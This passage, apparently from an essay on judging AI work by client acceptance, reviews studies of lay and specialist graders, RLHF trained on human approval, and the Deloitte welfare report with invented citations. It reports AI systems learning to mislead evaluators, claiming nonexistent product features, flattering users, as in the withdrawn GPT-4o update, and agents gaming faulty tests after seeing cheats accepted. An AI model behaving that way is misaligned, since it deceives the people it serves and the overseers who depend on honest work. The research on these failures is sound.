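
The reworded translation shows one reason for the difference. Linguists had paraphrased an existing translation as heavily as they could, so the result was correct but not literal. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check against the original. Such preferences had already affected claims about progress. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes how a 2018 claim that machines had matched professional translators rested on ratings by bilingual crowd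 workers.

Machine translation has improved a great deal since then, and professionals' judgments of it have changed too. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) compared how the 2024 competition's own annotators and two new groups judged its English–Russian translations, one by a person and seven by machines.

| Graders | Median time per translated segment | Errors marked | Major errors marked |
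|---|---|---|---|
| Competition annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators, no translation degree required | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The in-house evaluators followed essentially the same procedure as the competition's annotators and found five times as many errors. Most of that difference must come from who the evaluators were and how long they took. The professionals used a more detailed procedure, which may explain some of the additional errors they marked. Nobody has a definitive list of the errors in these texts, so a longer list could include complaints that other professionals would dismiss.

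In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), professional translators and in-house evaluators received the same training materials, but the professionals took a median of 14 minutes per segment and the evaluators took 5. The evaluators marked almost as many major errors as the professionals did, but caught only about half of what the professionals marked. Still, a careful lay grader with a few minutes was much closer to a professional than to an annotator who spent 34 seconds. Time alone doesn't bring lay graders level with specialists, because specialists seem to use more of it.

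A lay grader's inability to judge accuracy doesn't always favour the machine. In Popov and colleagues' study, professionals rated two of the machine translations above the human one for accuracy, with the best at 83.7 out of 100 against 80.8. They rated the human translation higher for fluency, at 87.1 against 84.1. A Russian client who reads no English can judge only the fluency, and so might well choose the human version and get the less accurate text.

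### Advice that readers would follow

The consequences are more serious when the reader plans to act on the text. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), a preprint of a study published in NEJM AI in 2025, lay readers evaluated answers to medical questions written by doctors or by AI, with the AI answers being of either high or low accuracy. The readers couldn't reliably tell which answers were the AI's. On average, they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers slightly above the doctors' on every measure, including validity and trustworthiness, though these differences were not statistically significant.

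A patient who cannot check an answer has little reason to reject a bad one that seems as valid as a doctor's. According to the preprint, trust in such answers could lead people to accept harmful or ineffective advice.

In an experiment on emotional support, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026, *What Users Cannot See*) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. Some replies endorsed the poster's account of events, for instance by agreeing that a friend had acted out of malice. This can be appropriate, but it can also harden a mistaken view. Two clinically trained annotators and 94 lay US adults checked replies for this and other behaviours. The lay group did not know that AI had written them.

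A majority of the lay raters spotted the endorsement in 18 of the 30 cases where both annotators had identified one. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. GPT-5.6 endorsed more when told to reply as a friend than as a therapist, but lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4).

The specialists had limited agreement with each other on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. The average lay rating matched the average specialist rating about as well, at 0.41, although individual lay raters hardly agreed at all. A third specialist might have sided with the lay group on some of the missed endorsements.

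Lay people also seem to like legal advice from AI. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports three experiments with a total of 288 lay participants. When they did not know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on advice from a language model than from a lawyer. No specialist graded the advice, so the participants may have been right to prefer the model's.

In finance, by contrast, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated expert-style advice above AI-style advice on 9 of 10 measures. They thought it more readable, safer and less likely to mislead a novice. The differences were modest, at just under half a standard deviation for readability, but they show that lay graders don't always favour AI.

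Preferring the expert's style doesn't mean a person can recognise bad advice, though. In a laboratory study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), investors who talked with AI advisers did not necessarily know what good advice was. The adviser's personality also changed how investors saw it, which could lead them to place more trust in advisers that gave worse advice.

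### What lay graders go by

Lack of specialist knowledge doesn't fully explain why lay graders miss errors. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) asked business professionals to find mistakes in data analyses produced by AI. The researchers warned them that the AI often erred and paid them for finding flaws. The professionals still failed to detect serious flaws reliably, although spotting many of the flaws took only knowledge of the business or no special knowledge at all.

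The participants struggled to follow the reasoning even after the researchers had clarified the jargon and separated the steps. Some seemed uninterested in the method and wanted charts that showed them what to do. A busy client may well read a report the same way, and telling clients to be careful won't help much if they dislike the kind of reading needed to find the error.

An assertive tone can also make factual errors harder for lay graders to catch. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) instructed language models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors crowd workers found with those the researchers found. The crowd workers generally missed more factual errors, and the gap widened when the text was more assertive. The researchers served as the experts and knew what they were testing, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

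In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers compared answers, some with deliberate mistakes, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings. For accuracy, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major factual errors scored 955. Under the usual Elo formula, the correct answer would win about 51% of direct comparisons. The specialists were good at finding the factual errors, though not perfect.

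In that experiment, specialists judging helpfulness clearly preferred longer answers, while the crowd favoured them only slightly. In the legal advice experiments, the answers lay people preferred were shorter. Joshua Krook, one of the researchers, told Lawyers Weekly that the language model used fewer words and more complicated language than the lawyers, and that people may have taken this for sophistication. In the finance study, by contrast, people found the AI's style harder to read and marked it down. Lay graders apparently do not always reward the same style.

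A client's existing beliefs may also affect how they judge the work. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who represent themselves in court are especially likely to believe a wrong answer that fits their existing theory of the law, and more likely to describe their case in ways that lead a model into error. The argument is plausible, but it needs to be tested by giving the same wrong answer to people with different beliefs about the law.

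### Specialists can be misled too

Replacing lay graders with specialists would remove some false acceptances, but specialists also approve work that later proves disappointing. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) tested this with research proposals. After specialists had scored ideas by AI and by human experts, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from both groups, and reviewers scored the results.

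The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas for expected effectiveness before anyone carried them out, 6.00 against 4.83, according to figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 4.13, while the human ideas had barely changed, at 4.78. The AI's ideas did not score significantly lower than the human ones at the end, but their scores fell significantly more on every measure.

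The reviewers had the right training, but they didn't have the result of the experiment, so they had to guess whether each idea would work. The AI's ideas looked better than they were. A second specialist reading the same proposals would probably not have solved this problem.

Specialists can also miss errors that are visible in the work itself. In *EduPanel* (2026), specialists checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If they had accepted everything they didn't object to, they would have accepted 90% of the correct assessments (s) and 56% of the flawed ones (f). At those rates, raising the share of correct assessments by ten percentage points would have raised the acceptance rate by only 3.4 points.

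Specialists also differ in the standards they apply. GDPval's specialists agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and in mental health the disagreement can be systematic. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), one specialist gave 170 AI responses a 4 out of 5 for keeping appropriate boundaries, and a colleague gave 163 of them a 2. If acceptance required at least a 3, nearly all of these responses would have passed with the first specialist and failed with the second.

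*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) comes closer to grading agent deliverables, since specialists and non-specialists rated agents' analyses for a lung cancer research task. The two specialists' scores for overall quality differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39 points that separated the two kinds of agent. The non-specialists did not agree well with one another either. The sample was small, but a comparison between two groups is hard to interpret when the graders within each group disagree.

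Specialists may prefer AI work because of its quality. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas and colleagues (2026) asked 16 US law professors to compare answers to students' contract law questions without knowing who had written them. The AI won 75% of the comparisons with other professors' answers, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. Stanford University (2026) reports that the professors also flagged the AI's answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than their peers' answers. These judges could recognise a wrong statement of the law, so their preference is better evidence of quality than the lay participants' willingness to act on legal advice. The evidence would be stronger if someone had checked the winning answers for errors the professors missed.

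### Whose taste counts

So far the specialists have had an advantage because someone could, at least in principle, show that a translation or diagnosis was wrong, which is not true of fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words, written in the style of 50 well-known authors by AI models and by people trained in top US creative writing programmes. Twenty-eight writers with that training and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which.

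The researchers first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and examples. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works.

| Share of choices that favoured the AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
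| Closeness to the author's style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the fine-tuned percentages directly. For the other rows they give odds ratios, which are the square of the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. For example, an odds ratio of 0.13 means odds of √0.13, or 0.36 to 1, which is a probability of about 27%.

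Without fine-tuning, the trained writers and the general readers would have disagreed about which writer to hire. They agreed after fine-tuning, partly because it removed habits such as clichés that had put off the trained writers. The general readers had not minded prose that an AI detector could identify as machine-written.

It's hard to call the general readers mistaken. A publisher who wants a popular novel needs them to enjoy it, and a trained writer's dislike of a familiar phrase may reflect the habits of writing workshops. The specialist judges had also written the competing human excerpts. None judged their own work, but they may have favoured prose by people with similar training. A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), added 131 lay judges because expert writers do not always represent the people who buy books.

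But the general readers' agreement on writing quality was close to chance, so they had no shared taste that could stand in for the client's. Their kappa was 0.08 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. A publisher can therefore infer little from a 57% majority about what any one reader will like.

Specialists' tastes differ too. *DesignPref* (2025) collected 12,000 comparisons of screen designs from 20 professional designers. A model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's preferences better than a model trained on a pooled set 20 times as large. A panel of strangers is probably a poor guide to one client's preferences for the same reason, so the client who ordered the work is the best grader when quality is a matter of taste.

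Clients can also change their minds on a closer look. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 readers compared professional and AI translations of recent novels. They couldn't reliably detect the AI versions and found them reasonable. They slightly preferred the human versions when reading longer stretches, but the preference was statistically significant only in close reading. Each book had only two readers. Readers also often preferred whichever version they believed was human, so that belief may explain some of the preference.

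In public voting, early votes can also influence later ones. *UI-Bench* (2025), a test of AI tools for designing websites and apps, cites evidence that a single early upvote can raise a post's final score by about 25%. Anyone who wants to know what clients like should ask each client separately, before they see other people's ratings.

Some disputes that seem to be about taste are about whether the work will function. Suppose a restaurant owner loves a menu in delicate script, and a designer objects that diners won't be able to read it in dim light. The owner may well agree once the designer explains this. But if the designer objects only that the script is out of fashion, the owner can reasonably ignore the objection, because it doesn't affect whether the menu works.

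Researchers could apply the same test to fiction by showing general readers the trained writers' criticisms and letting them choose again. Readers who switched would have missed something they cared about the first time. Those who kept their choice would have different tastes from the writers, and their preference should count in the acceptance rate.

### Where the two groups agree

Lay and specialist graders tend to agree when anyone can perceive the quality being judged. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), crowd workers do well at simple image labelling and at deciding whether a text is positive or negative, but not at judging an analysis of a geopolitical crisis. Using specialist graders would therefore probably change the results less for the Remote Labor Index, where clients can see or hear most faults, than for tax advice.

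The groups also mostly agree on empathy, since patients need no medical training to judge whether a message sounds kind. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a meta-analysis, found that patients, clinicians and third parties nearly all rated AI replies as at least as empathetic as doctors'. On average, the AI replies scored about one standard deviation higher.

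Lay and specialist graders can also agree on technical subjects when the material is familiar enough. In *Large language model answers medical questions about standard pathology reports*, gastroenterologists and patients rated answers to six questions. Both groups were more satisfied with the AI's answers on the first three and preferred the other answers on the fourth. On the last two, the gastroenterologists were again less satisfied with the AI's answers, but the patients had no clear preference.

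## Models trained on human approval

Developers also use people's verdicts to train models, not just to evaluate finished work as in the previous section. Approval is then the training target as well as the measure of the work, and a model can earn it by doing the task better or by becoming more convincing.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

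1. The model writes answers to a large number of prompts.
2. People judge the answers.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that it becomes more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

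In the second step, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people may give a yes or no, rank several answers, or write suggestions for improvement. A developer could use this procedure unchanged to train a model on hypothetical acceptance, by asking people for a yes or no on whether a client would accept the work.

RLHF helped make language models usable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large Llama model without this training. When asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it produced what looks like a news item about President Bush signing an executive order. Anyone can see this is a poor answer, so human ratings are a good way to train out answers like it. Ratings are less reliable for faults the raters can't see.

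### An experiment with timed evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on human approval and tested whether people could still judge their output. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

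In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for question answering. One learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The other learned from ratings of arguments about passages like these. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

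| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Incorrect outputs approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness (c in the formula for the acceptance rate) barely improved in any of the three settings, while f rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs after the training (558 seconds, up from 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

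A further experiment suggests that the reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct work instead, correctness improved and false approvals rose much less.

### How the outputs became harder to check

Before RLHF, the model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. It might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

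The programs changed in a similar way. The trained model made fewer of the errors that evaluators used to spot, such as reading past the end of a list. It also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. Incorrect programs could then pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. Evaluators were still more likely to approve the trained model's program, because the untrained model's usually failed their first test.

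A client who receives a spreadsheet might check it much as these students checked programs, by trying a few easy inputs. Training an agent on such clients' approval would reward it for getting the easy inputs right.

### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found serious problems in the code behind these results. The code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

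The researchers then used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Still, the result shows that training on approval can improve the work when the model can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it.

Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues pointed out that the paper had not mentioned this choice. The criticism is fair, since the paper presented its set-up as standard practice. But a judge who sees the argument and none of the evidence is in much the same position as Anna with her tax memo, so the experiment may be better evidence about clients like her than about ordinary RLHF.

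The critics also ran the newer model with the original flaws restored, and accuracy stayed close to chance. They had defined the misleading behaviour as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy, so they concluded that it had disappeared. A rise in reward with no gain in accuracy would still concern anyone grading by acceptance.

These objections apply less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the rest were complete. It also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has rerun this part without these limits.

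In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop where the customer sees only a product's price and asks an AI assistant about its features. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small model, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant's data showed that a product lacked the requested feature, it claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% afterwards. When the data had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

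In the first case, the assistant had access to the right answer. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than simply more confused. A model this small is weak evidence about current agents, but the experiment closely resembles acceptance at handover, when the customer is pleased but has not yet used the product.

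### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback. Users, like clients, have a stake in the answer, whereas paid raters usually don't. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings, and had to withdraw it in April 2025.

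OpenAI finished releasing a GPT‑4o update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, described the updated model as overly flattering or agreeable and attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

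OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. User ratings were therefore probably one of several causes, but OpenAI published no experiment that isolated their effect.

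OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning of the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of them tracked sycophancy for release decisions. OpenAI also compared it with the old model in a trial, and the small group of users who had the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

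OpenAI released the update because users responded well to it in a trial, and later called that decision wrong. The trial was a poor check on the new training signal because it also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. If people rate agreeable answers too highly, training on their ratings will make the model more agreeable, and testing with the same ratings will make that change look like an improvement. Only the expert testers judged the update differently, and their doubts were too vague to outweigh the user data.

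After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and allow behaviour problems to block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some early versions to volunteers. It kept using user feedback but said it would change how it collected ratings so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

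Researchers had seen the risk before the GPT-4o update. According to Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people can prefer answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful.

Later experiments tested this on people with a stake in the answer. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either affirmed what they had done or did not. In another experiment, 804 people read one reply to an imagined conflict. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

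In the live conversations, participants who discussed their conflict with the sycophantic version also felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues published the final version of the study in *Science* in March 2026, adding a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 participants. Whether people were told that a reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to these effects.

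People may also choose a sycophantic assistant after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other assistants to cite the usefulness of its advice. If clients are asked only whether they would hire an agent again, their answers might therefore not reflect how useful its work was.

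More flattery doesn't always win more approval, though. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini three sets of instructions, and also tested it without any.

| Version | Correct after a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first and remain respectful | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to be agreeable but allowed gentle criticism | 44.7% |
| Told to agree even against the facts | 8.7% |

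Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model, which had no special instructions. They also rated the accuracy-first version lower for respect and trust. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model. A developer who trains on approval may gain little from a model that agrees with everything, and may still lose approval by making the ordinary model more accurate.

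The policy questions had no correct answers, so these people weren't knowingly choosing errors. They may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement, and the experiment can't separate the two. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the versions. The final emails did not differ detectably in quality, so sycophantic feedback may do little harm in simple work.

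### A market analysis with a wrong sales figure

None of these experiments involved a client who paid for a finished report, but sycophancy could affect such a report too. Suppose a company that makes bicycle trailers commissions a market analysis. In its brief, the company says it sold 40,000 trailers last year, up from 32,000, and asks whether to build a second production line. The sales ledger in the input files shows that shops returned 12,000 of the 40,000, so actual sales were 28,000. The present line can make 45,000 a year, and the whole market is 200,000.

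| | Report that uses the client's figure | Report that corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales last year | 40,000 | 28,000 |
| Market share | 20% | 14% |
| Change on the year before | +25% | −12.5% |
| Next year at the same rate | 50,000 | 24,500 |
| Advice | Build the second line | Keep the present line |

Both reports answer the brief and can have correct arithmetic, clear charts and a firm recommendation. The first includes congratulations on a good year, while the second opens with bad news and implies that the client misread their own ledger. Some clients would be grateful for the correction, and others would ask for a new version that uses their own numbers.

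How far training could magnify a mild preference follows from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A common way to build a reward model assumes that the chance of a person preferring report A to report B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is the reward for each report. If clients prefer the flattering report 60% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In an idealised version of the fourth step of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the flattering report by e^(β × 0.41), or 1.5^β. Here β measures how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the original model.

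Suppose the agent uses the wrong figure in 30% of its drafts before training, and every report of the same type earns the same reward. Training raises that share to 39% when β is 1, 59% when β is 3 and 76% when β is 5. Strong training therefore makes the wrong figure the agent's usual choice, even though clients prefer the flattering reports by only 60 to 40. If clients accept 90% of the flattering reports and 80% of the corrected ones, training with β at 5 raises the acceptance rate from 83% to about 88% but lowers the share of sound reports from 70% to 24%.

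Shapira and colleagues note that training barely increases sycophancy when the original model is confident enough that it almost never agrees with the false claim. But rewards that favoured agreement were common in their computational experiments. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

An agent can also repeat a wrong figure because it never opened the ledger. A researcher could test for sycophancy by giving the agent the same files with a brief that leaves out the 40,000. If it then reports 28,000, it can read the ledger and was deferring to the client when it repeated the 40,000. Naveed and Fain used a similar comparison for feedback on written work. When a user said they really liked the work, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

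### Agents that see a cheat accepted

An agent can also respond to acceptance without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned the expected wrong answer. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

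Agents working alone cheated in 4 of 60 cases. A later experiment used the same model and the same rule against cheating, but added a sentence to the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be labelled as accepted. This time, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Knowing how acceptance worked was apparently enough to change what many of the agents tried to do.

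Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted had a larger effect. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that line. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Agents may have used the cheat partly as a working method, because every honest attempt they could see had failed.

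The habit persisted within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The "accepted" label came from an automatic test, and no client had looked at the code. The results apply best where agents can see which earlier deliverables passed. A consultancy that gives its agents a folder of accepted reports as examples would also show them any undetected faults. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

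### When acceptance is only a measurement

A defender of grading by acceptance could answer that evaluating a model doesn't train it. The graders in the Remote Labor Index don't adjust any model, and a developer can train on correctness while somebody else measures acceptance. This is a good, though limited, answer to the results on RLHF. A model can find far more to exploit in the thousands of individual verdicts that train a reward model than in one published percentage.

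But developers use scores to choose between models. Wen and colleagues observe that companies use ratings from Chatbot Arena to evaluate, train and advertise their models. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update was only a measurement, but OpenAI used the results to decide which model to release to the public. A model's score can also rise without retraining, as GPT-5's did on GDPval after a prompt change.

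Shapira and colleagues show that a system can get the same effect as training by writing several answers and delivering the one with the highest predicted rating. In the trailer example, 30% of drafts use the wrong, flattering sales figure, and the reward model always scores those higher. The highest-rated of four drafts will therefore use that figure 76% of the time (1 − 0.7^4). This matches the result of the strongest training in the earlier calculation, even though the agent is unchanged. The critic in the Remote Labor Index could produce a similar effect through revision.

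None of this shows that any developer has tuned a model towards the acceptance rates in the Remote Labor Index or the MIT survey. If one did, much of the tuning would probably be welcome for work that customers can judge by looking at it, such as animation. The risk is greater for tax advice or market analysis, and it grows with the number of decisions that depend on the score. Measuring acceptance once, on finished models, is unlikely to affect training, but a leaderboard that developers quote at every release could.

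## The Deloitte report and what contract law does after acceptance

In most evaluations a grader's verdict is final, but a paying client can accept a deliverable and find a serious fault weeks later. This happened in 2025 to an Australian government department that had accepted a report from the consulting firm Deloitte. Australian agencies have since released letters and emails that show what the department checked, what it missed and what it did when it learned of the fault.

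### Invented sources

In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review independently whether the Targeted Compliance Framework worked as intended. The framework is an automated system that penalises people on welfare, for example by pausing their payments. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and the department put the 237-page document on its website that month, according to the Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025).

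Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. The book did not exist. Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

On 22 August, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of faults in Deloitte's report, and the department has since released the correspondence. The report cited two nonexistent books attributed to Crawford on six pages, and an article by another academic that apparently did not exist. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to justify a point about software design, though the article argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare.

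Five days later, the journalist asked about the report's quotation from *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on the government's automated welfare debts. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the orders, but the orders have no such paragraphs, and the quotation was invented. Rudge told the Associated Press that he considered the invented quotation more serious than the false references, because the report was effectively an audit of the department's compliance with the law.

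### What the client had checked

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had looked at the footnotes before delivery. On 1 July, a staff member sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems in the draft, according to further emails from the department. The list covered broken links in 11 footnotes, mostly caused by a stray space in the web address, and three problems with page numbers. None of the items concerned whether the cited works existed.

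After the journalist's emails, staff went through the references and marked each as accurate or in need of review. They could not find some of the works. Other references had the wrong date, the wrong authors or, in one case, the wrong Senate committee. Much of this checking took only a web search, so the department could have caught many of the errors in July if it had looked. The Carney citation was harder to catch, because someone had to read the article and compare it with Deloitte's point.

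### How Deloitte used AI

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter dated 2 September that the Department of Finance later released. The client had agreed to let Deloitte analyse the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI assistant to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others. The following month, Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

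Deloitte and its client, the department, disagree about what Deloitte told the department. Deloitte claimed in a letter that it had explained what caused the errors. The department replied that Deloitte had never attributed them to AI.

The corrected report disclosed only the agreed tool. Rudge called this a confession that AI had done the core analysis and said the recommendations could no longer be trusted, as Edmund Tadros and Paul Karp reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025). The letters, which became public later, weaken his argument because they attribute the false citations to late formatting work, not the code analysis. Still, if Deloitte's reviewers missed an invented quotation from a court, they may have missed errors in the code analysis too. An independent check of that analysis would settle the question better than Deloitte's assurances.

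### A partial refund

On 8 September, the department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. It argued that this payment depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the money. On 3 October, the department published a corrected version without the invented quotation or the nonexistent works. According to the web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department replaced that version on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

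A department spokesman told Tadros and Karp that the substance of the review remained and the recommendations had not changed. But in its letter to Deloitte, the department had warned that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations".

The department's support is some evidence that the findings were right, because a client has little reason to defend criticism of itself that it believes is wrong. Joseph Brookes reported in *‘Failure on top of failure’* that the review did not give the government the assurance it wanted, and raised questions about how the department had failed for years to fix serious defects. But the department had published the report and begun acting on it, so it was not neutral.

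The original report was a false acceptance, because its errors mattered enough for the client to demand money back once it learned of them. The report was still useful to the client, but a yes-or-no grade can't record both facts.

### Two similar cases

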